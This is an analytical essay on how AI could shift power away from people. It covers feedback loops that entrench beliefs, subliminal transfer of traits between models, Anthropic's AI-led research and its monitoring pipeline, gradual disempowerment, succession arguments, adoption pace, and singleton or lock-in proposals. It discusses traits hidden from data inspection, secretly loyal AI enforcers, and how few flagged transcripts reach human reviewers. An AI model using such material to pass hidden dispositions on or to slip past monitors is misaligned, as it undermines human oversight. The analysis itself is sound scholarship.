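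The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each user's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each user gives the AI's (λ₂). A weight of 1 means taking the other party's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no greater than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence compounds faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are only slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking also works against false consensus. They leave open whether these effects would be strong enough to prevent it.

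They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on topics from an online debating forum. The same model played an expert authority, which took its views from theirs. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale. In one run, about US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire, a group split into two opposed camps became nearly unanimous after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so convergence was the expected result.

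The real-world data are less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a separate website over about a year. They measured how varied the users' concepts were, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found the same direction of change on all six measures of variety, but only two of those results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred.

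People's requests are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since someone who learns what a chatbot is good for may ask it a narrower range of things without his beliefs narrowing. The beliefs that this loop would entrench also come from people in the first place. The study is therefore relevant to whether enough people will still hold rival ideas when they want to change something, but it gives little reason to think that AI systems are gaining power of their own.

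### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model on text that another has produced. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B.

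If AI systems passed on dispositions this way, people who inspected the training data would find nothing wrong. The plotters Forethought describes hide a loyalty deliberately, but here a trait could spread without anyone knowing.

The effect seems fragile, though. Nief and colleagues studied student models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect grew and then shrank as they made the add-on larger, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also usually appeared only when the student received the same opening instructions as in training. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with blank ones, compared with 8.9% before training.

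A student model may acquire a somewhat different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested sets of 30 traits, such as favourite colours or cities, on five open models. A teacher told to prefer emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. These students were also trained with LoRA, and each began as a copy of the same model as its teacher, so the results do not answer the objection from Nief and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images, and a stronger effect when students trained on more of the teacher's data. Together, the experiments suggest that one generation of AI can pass unintended traits to the next, but they provide no evidence that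 it could reliably preserve a particular set of values over many generations.

### AI that works on AI

AI systems may influence the next generation more directly by doing the research that produces it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

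Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company conceded that AI ratings of AI work carry a risk and that no standard method exists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. The September figure comes from a different method, but it is still Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

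Even if the figure is accurate, it shows who carries out the work, not who decides what the next model should be like. The details of supervision are better evidence of where control might slip. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person, although staff also supervise the agents' ordinary work. The technology news site The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, the sort of delay Sahoo expects institutions to remove.

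Anthropic could instead keep the delay. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. People at Anthropic still choose Claude's successors, though Claude helps them a great deal.

### Whether succession would be bad

Some people, most famously the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, think a transfer of power to AI could be acceptable or even good. Every generation gives way to another whose values differ from its own, and few parents consider that a catastrophe. If AI systems could one day think more clearly than people, care about more and discover more, then insisting on permanent human rule might be only a preference for one's own kind. Jefferson denied that the dead may govern the living, and someone who counts AI systems among the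 living could object on similar grounds if humanity made its own control permanent.

The main reply is that drift does not ensure that AI successors would be worthy. Kulveit and colleagues recall Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated conscious experience. Competition would select the systems that were best at gaining resources, whether or not they could feel or value anything. Even a person who would gladly hand the future to wise and happy machines therefore has reason to oppose a process in which nobody checks whether the machines are wise or happy. People alive now would also bear the loss, and few have agreed to it.

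This reply does not show that Sutton's values are mistaken, and much of it would no longer apply if people somehow established that AI systems had rich and admirable lives. Until then, waiting seems safer, because people can give up control later but may be unable to take it back once they have lost it.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

An obvious objection to the drift argument is that AI systems have owners. If developers learn to make AI do what people intend, an owner could instruct it to protect his interests and to warn him when he is losing influence. Voters could require the same of the systems their government uses. Kulveit and colleagues answer that reliable obedience from each system is not enough. A chief executive asks for higher profits, a minister asks for faster decisions, and both get what they asked for, but the combined effect of many such requests is that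 people decide less. None of these leaders can easily stop alone without falling behind.

On ownership, the paper cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats did not command the entrepreneurs, who were their rivals, whereas the owner of an obedient AI system does command it. The owner may be closer to an heir who has let a steward run his estate for thirty years. The heir can still dismiss the steward, but he no longer knows which fields are profitable. Whether an owner in that position has lost power depends on whether he could find out what he no longer knows, and honest AI might make that easier than it has ever been.

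Competition may also favour people. Companies that ignore their customers usually lose them, and AI should make it cheaper to discover what customers want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies serve whoever has money to spend, and that most people's money comes from work. But if the profits from AI go to human shareholders who spend them, companies will still have people to serve, though perhaps very few. The problem then becomes the one Hadshar describes.

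Power would pass to AI systems themselves only if the money stopped returning to people altogether. That could happen if the law let AI own assets, or if automated companies traded mainly with one another and reinvested whatever they earned. Shareholders could resist this by demanding dividends, and legislators could forbid AI to own property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such a ban but doubt that it would last in one country alone, because countries without one might become the richest and most powerful.

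## The view that institutions will adapt in time

Fears of a coup and of gradual drift both depend on AI taking over much of the work of firms, armies and governments fairly soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect this to take decades, which would give courts, legislatures and employers time to adjust. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, and not as a superintelligence that will sweep existing institutions aside.

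### Why adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law.

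Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays better than radiologists do. A company still has to build software that connects it to hospital records, and a hospital has to buy that software and retrain its staff. Before most hospitals follow, insurers must agree to pay and courts must settle who is liable for a missed tumour. A better model speeds up only some of these steps. In a guide published in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system that improved its own design could not remove them. They also argue that society has many chances to shape AI's benefits and harms, because these arise when people put AI to use.

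People who hold this view have some striking examples of slow uptake. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but the tasks counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

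The example of the thinking models also counts against the argument that people adopt AI slowly. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Much of the delay that looked like slow human habit came from an inconvenient menu, which one company fixed in a single release. Courts and insurers are harder to redesign, so the argument is stronger for institutions than for individual users.

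Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result makes the prediction look doubtful, although giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, particularly if AI learns to improve itself, and that they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

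### Adoption in 2026

The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey question did not change over that period. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would not be using AI until 2031. This is only a rough guide, because technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, but it is consistent with a transition that takes many years.

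Revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had planned for growth of ten times, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026).

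These figures are compatible because the Census survey counts a firm once, whether it pays for one chatbot subscription or runs a thousand AI agents. Revenue also includes spending by consumers and foreign customers. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that access matters less than how much people use AI and what they use it for. The amount of use has grown fast recently, which a count of firms does not show.

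The effects of this use are harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit was only 37% and had not risen. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Something other than writing code was limiting the programmers' output, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

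Slow economic effects are poor evidence that institutions remain easy to change. The benefits office in the invented case lost its caseworkers years before anyone tried to stop using the software, and nobody could have seen the problem in its productivity figures. National averages are also a poor guide to the risk of a coup, which might require only one army to buy robots. Slow diffusion would delay gradual disempowerment, but preventing it would depend on how people used the extra time.

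### Resilience and its demands on government

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to use that time to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defends this approach in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Safety then depends on whether a given ability helps attackers more than defenders.

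Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet by themselves, developers built safer browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Defenders also came to rely on automated tools, freely available for years, that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. The transition was painful, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk too, and want governments to fund defences for them now. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

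People who hold this view think that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading would be more burdensome and less effective than adapting to it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Openly downloadable models trail the best private ones by only a few months. To delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer than that, a government would have to restrict open models, and perhaps license each new release or limit where researchers travel. The next powerful technology would lead to calls for similar restrictions. Restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore give officials permanent power over what citizens may build and publish, exercised by emergency order and hard to contest.

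Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every intervention. They think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

The plan's main weakness is that it depends on competent government. Resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to act on warnings. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, decades of added veto points and procedure have made it hard for the American state to act. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing rules, which people on both sides of the AI debate support. Their guide gives air traffic control as an example of slow diffusion, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology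 despite the obvious drawbacks. The government may be just as slow to respond to AI.

### Why institutions change, and why they clog

Economists disagree about how common such paralysis is. In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020) argue that most institutions are in flux, though earlier choices shape how they change. People judge a reform partly by the later reforms it would make possible, so they may reject a change they would like if no others followed.

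The 2012 paper *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* gives the example of an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give power to the middle class, who would then introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite's income is 5 a year under absolutism, 8 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that the constitutional monarchy would last a year. Reform would raise the elite's income by 3 in the first year and lower it by 3 in every later year. If the elite values each year's income at more than half as much as the previous year's, it will refuse reform, and the country will remain an absolute monarchy even though both groups would prefer a constitutional one.

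A ministry might likewise refuse to create a modest appeals board for its AI system, even if the board would improve the system, for fear that the board would later demand the power to switch it off. The theory gives some support to the hopeful view, because a shift in who holds power can allow change in an arrangement that has been stuck for decades, and AI could well cause such a shift. However, the resulting changes can concentrate power as easily as disperse it, so institutions can change constantly without adapting successfully.

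Mancur Olson, an American economist, was gloomier about stable countries. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) he argued that they accumulate interest groups which block reform. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than the general public, and once they exist they tend to last. An industry whose members earn 1% of national income will lobby for a tariff that brings them $1 million and costs the country $50 million, because their share of the loss is only about $500,000. In principle they would gain from any policy that cost the country less than 100 times what it brought them. As such groups multiply, the economy becomes slower to adopt new technology and to move workers and money where they are needed.

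Olson thought this helped explain why Britain, which had long been stable, grew slowly after the Second World War. In West Germany and Japan, dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of the old interest groups, and both countries grew fast. But they also had ruined factories to rebuild and foreign technology to copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interest groups.

AI might weaken these groups without a war. Some professions keep their privileges because only their members have the necessary expertise, and AI could supply it more cheaply. Organised interests also benefit because ordinary people have no time to read a 900-page bill. An AI assistant could find the clause that costs them money, explain it and help them write to their representative. Scattered consumers might then campaign almost as cheaply as an industry association.

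But lobbyists can use the same assistants, and the law still decides who may practise medicine or appear in court. The *AI as Normal Technology* guide reports that competition in legal services is so intense that productivity gains can feed an arms race with little benefit to society. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage. AI companies are also a small group with a lot at stake, the kind Olson expected to organise well. Breaking up the old groups would be risky too, because unions and professional bodies that delay useful reforms can also refuse to cooperate with a ruler who breaks the law.

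### Allen's case for democratic renewal

Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, wants to repair the ordinary institutions of representation. In *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023), she argues that political equality is part of justice, not just a means to other goods. People need a share in running their institutions, so an AI administration that provided excellent services but gave citizens no say would still treat them unjustly. Many defences of adaptation judge institutions by their results, and by that standard it is hard to explain what would be wrong with such an administration.

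Allen also co-chaired a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose report, *Our Common Purpose* (2020), made 31 recommendations. They include a larger House of Representatives, independent commissions to draw electoral districts, fixed terms for Supreme Court justices and ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The House has had 435 seats for more than a century, while the population has more than tripled, so each member represents far more people than the system's designers intended. The commission hopes that people who feel represented will take part more, and that their participation will make government more responsive.

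The sequence is plausible, but the commission could not show that these reforms would produce it, and getting them adopted is hard. Members of Congress would have to vote to dilute their own influence. Voters have been wary too. Those in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon all rejected ranked-choice voting in November 2024. Allen's aims remain attractive, but these obstacles suggest that democratic renewal may be slow even where no powerful AI company opposes it.

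### An AI mediator

AI might help if part of the problem is that discussion is slow and expensive. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports a test of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that mediates political disagreements and is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as an election combines votes, and showed the group the top statements. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

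In all, 5,734 people took part. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The main findings also held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants without professional training. The experiment also measured agreement, not whether groups reached wiser conclusions. An AI that pools opinions and returns the result to everyone works much like the loop that Qiu and colleagues fear could entrench false beliefs. The round of criticism gives some protection because dissenters can object before the group settles on a statement.

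Larger exercises have followed with different tools. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county voted on roughly 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped summarise more than a million votes. Few local governments could have analysed that many by hand. The exercise made it easier for residents to be heard, but the results were only advice to planners and gave residents no power to overrule anyone.

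### Whether AI damages the ability to adapt

The participants in Tessler's experiment found common ground without talking to one another, which the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) would see as a loss. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that institutions adapt through human expertise, deliberation and relationships, and that AI erodes all three. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law, education or journalism. If they are right, slow adoption of AI would not help institutions much, because they would be losing their ability to adapt in the meantime.

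People learn expertise from one another on the job, and newcomers adapt what they learn to changed conditions. Giving that work to AI interrupts this process. People stop practising if the AI is usually right, and someone must spend time finding and fixing its errors if it is wrong. Deliberation suffers because software applies rules without giving staff a chance to question them. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a false warning of an American missile attack and declined to report it as real. They argue that AI has nothing at stake and no reason to defy its superiors. Relationships weaken when people take problems to an agreeable chatbot instead of a difficult colleague, and so lose practice at handling disagreement.

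The evidence for these claims is uneven. In one survey, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. In another, among workers who received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves, 54% considered the colleagues who sent it less creative and 42% considered them less trustworthy. These surveys make the proposed mechanisms credible, but they record people's impressions over a short period. The essay also cites reports that an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration invented studies, and the case of about 30,000 Dutch parents whom an algorithm falsely accused of welfare fraud. Both are serious failures, but neither shows that the institution became less able to correct itself.

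Other parts of the argument rest on imagined cases or on assertion. In one case, an AI system sends a taxpayer a $100,000 bill that nobody can explain. Most people would agree that this is arbitrary government, but a law could require an explanation or forbid the bill. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces an original idea. That claim is about current systems, whose limits have been changing quickly. Their point about Petrov is more durable, because even a very capable system might be trained never to disobey.

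The essay calls AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes well beyond its evidence. It doesn't compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, or measure how well either kind adapted afterwards. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objected in a 2026 response that the essay compares AI with an idealised institution (discussed in Paul Horwitz's 2026 review for Jotwell). Someone who can't afford a lawyer must often choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all, so a competent human lawyer is the wrong standard for judging the help they get from AI.

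Horwitz finds the objection somewhat beside the point, because he values the essay for treating institutions as social processes, not merely as producers of diplomas or verdicts. But he doubts that AI started the decline. Public trust had been falling for years, and he thinks many leaders had already stopped defending their institutions' rules. He cites *The New York Times*, whose publisher gave way in 2020 to a staff revolt against the opinion editor. AI may be speeding up a loss of commitment that would continue without it.

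Hartzog and Silbey want to ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition surveillance, and consider transparency only a first step. For most other uses, the damage they describe depends on what an institution does with the people whose work AI takes over. A court could use AI to search precedents while its junior lawyers kept drafting opinions and arguing about them. It would save less money than a court that dismissed its junior lawyers, but it would still have people who could notice when the law needed to change.

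## The case for lasting central authority

Fear of mistakes that nobody could later correct leads some thinkers to accept a central authority that nobody can easily remove. The idea is older than AI. Twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough "to establish a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe". Albert Einstein preferred a world government formed by agreement. In a 1947 article excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he argued that no country that joined should be free to leave, and admitted that this might lead to civil war. He thought world government was certain to come eventually, so the question was how much harm people would allow in the process.

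### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave this idea a more general form. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It need not resemble a huge bureaucracy, since a machine might guarantee security in the background while people ran everything else and hardly noticed it.

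Any singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain from restraint but nobody can safely show it alone. Bostrom also worries that unchecked competition could push the evolution of intelligent life in directions that nobody would choose. A singleton could also impose a worldwide ban on AI-owned property, which Kulveit and colleagues doubted would last if only one country adopted it. The fear of gradual drift is therefore a reason to want a singleton, despite the danger that people who fear a coup see in one.

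### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The case becomes stronger if some future technology would let a few people destroy a civilisation. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

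Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

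Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the alternative history, a government could close every physics department, but some of the students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

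Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether devastation with a new weapon would require a thousand such people or only one, and halving their number prevents it only if the new total falls below that threshold.

Bostrom concludes that general protection would require policing that stops people before they act. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

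Policing within countries would not be enough. Some weapons might give a decisive advantage to whichever state attacked first, and only an authority above states could reliably stop states from using them. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, even to protect their privacy, would endanger every other country.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a particular danger to appear before creating these powers, because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Agreement between states can take even longer. Both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. The powers might also have to last, because a dangerous discovery remains dangerous until somebody finds a defence. If the powers expired unless every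 state renewed them, one state could end the protection for everybody, much as Madison feared that a faction could let a good law lapse.

Bostrom does not recommend such an authority. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or global government.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The rarity of people who want a catastrophe is reassuring if a weapon requires skill or a large team, but much less so if anyone could make it in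 a kitchen. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but he favours avoiding especially dangerous research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a black ball exists, and civilisation's survival so far doesn't settle that.

### Stability as a protection for democracy

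A lasting authority might also protect people's freedom to change their institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that liberal democracy and basic rights may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run, because a free society can become a permanent dictatorship and, by definition, could never become free again. If the chance of this happening each year never shrinks, a society that lasts long enough will almost certainly become a permanent dictatorship. At an illustrative risk of 0.5% a year, a democracy would have only about an 8% chance of avoiding this for 500 years.

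AI could also accelerate the events that cause wars and shifts of power. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people might then live through a great deal of upheaval in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to live out their natural lifespans might have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be.

This argument supports protecting elections more than it supports protecting whoever wins them. It also leaves open which features of a society deserve protection. A libertarian group might want lasting limits on interference with individual freedom, while a religious group might want lasting reverence for its faith. Each could sincerely see its own demand as the minimum for any decent society.

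### Agreements that rivals cannot break

Rival states may fight even when both would prefer a compromise, because neither can trust the other to keep it. Suppose two states are willing to divide a disputed territory equally, but one will be far stronger in ten years. The rising state can promise to respect the border, but its future leaders will be able to ignore that promise. The weaker state may therefore attack now, while it still has a chance of winning. This is a commitment problem, since the rising state would benefit from being able to bind its future leaders to the agreement.

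AI might make such a commitment possible. *AGI and Lock-in* speculates that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent their compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The weaker state would no longer have to trust the stronger state's future leaders. A similar arrangement could enforce a ban on certain weapons or limits on an AI race that both sides want to slow.

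Both sides would need to be sure that the AI would do what they had agreed, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Each would also need to be sure that the AI wasn't secretly loyal to the other. An enforcer able to defeat either state would be extremely dangerous if its instructions contained a mistake, because the two governments might be unable to stop it even together. They could require it to accept any amendment that both approved. Neither could then escape the agreement alone, but their successors could change it together. This answers part of Jefferson's complaint about binding later generations, though it does little for citizens who disagree with both governments.

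### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

This calculation illustrates what someone must believe to accept a lasting authority. Suppose the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is 1% every year. The chance of surviving 100 years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If an authority cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

But the authority might become a tyranny that nobody can ever end. Let q be the chance that this happens during the century, assuming it does not depend on whether a catastrophe would have occurred. If the tyranny would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, a good outcome requires avoiding both. With r₀ as the yearly risk of catastrophe without the authority and r₁ as the risk with it, the authority is worth having only if:

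(1 − r₁)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − q) > (1 − r₀)¹⁰⁰

This is the same as:

q < 1 − [(1 − r₀) / (1 − r₁)]¹⁰⁰

In the example, q must be below about 60%. This threshold falls quickly if the world is safer to begin with. The following figures show this for an authority that always reduces the yearly risk to 0.1%.

| Yearly risk without the authority | Chance of surviving 100 years without it | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
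|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 74% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 10% |

When the risks are small, the formula means that the authority must add less risk of permanent tyranny each year than the risk of catastrophe it removes. It removes 0.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk a year in the first row and only 0.1 in the last.

Other assumptions matter just as much. If the tyranny would be twice as bad as the catastrophe, the 60% threshold falls to 30%. If it would be only half as bad, the authority would be worth having even if tyranny were certain, which may be a reason to distrust comparing the two harms this way. The calculation also assumes that a world without the authority has no risk of permanent tyranny, which anyone who takes AI-enabled coups seriously should reject. If that risk were 10% over the century and the authority removed it, the threshold in the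 last row would rise from about 10% to 19%.

The answer therefore depends on inputs that nobody knows. Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, or slightly under 0.2% a year, but this is his judgement and nobody can check it against past centuries. Estimates of q, the chance of tyranny once somebody has created a powerful world authority, are no firmer. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2008), guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more, but this is not an estimate of q because it doesn't assume that such an authority already exists.

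### Capture and the loss of correction

Caplan also thought that people who turned to world government to prevent catastrophes might be making totalitarianism more likely. Bostrom recognises the danger. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. A surveillance system kept in reserve would also be available to any leader who wanted to misuse it.

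Bostrom suggests designing the surveillance system so that it operates only with the permission of several independent bodies and shows officials only the information they need. In one version, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous recording of suspicious behaviour, and the authorities receive it in identifiable form only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigation. This would make casual abuse harder. But a government might gradually bring the independent bodies under its control, and citizens would have to trust that the system sent them every recording. Bostrom leaves open how well such safeguards would work in practice.

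He also argues that a careful project begun in calm conditions might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. If cities had already been destroyed, voters might accept almost any surveillance that promised to save the rest. This is a serious reply if people would build the system anyway, but it is much weaker if they might never build one, because the careful project would then create a means of oppression that might not otherwise have existed.

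A bad singleton would also lack the outside pressures that now help to correct bad governments, because it would have no rivals or neighbours. As Bostrom points out, a stagnating state may lose ground to its rivals, and its citizens may emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour. A singleton could preserve many different societies within its borders and let their inhabitants elect its leaders. These measures would keep new moral and political ideas alive, provided that the singleton could not abolish societies whose results it disliked.

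An authority that prevented dangerous inventions would find it harder to leave science alone, because it would have to stop some research before anyone knew the results. It could wrongly forbid work that would have led to a defence, and outsiders would struggle to expose the mistake if publishing the evidence were illegal. Reviewers working in secret could examine the decisions, but they might come to share the authority's assumptions.

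### Whether a narrower measure would be enough

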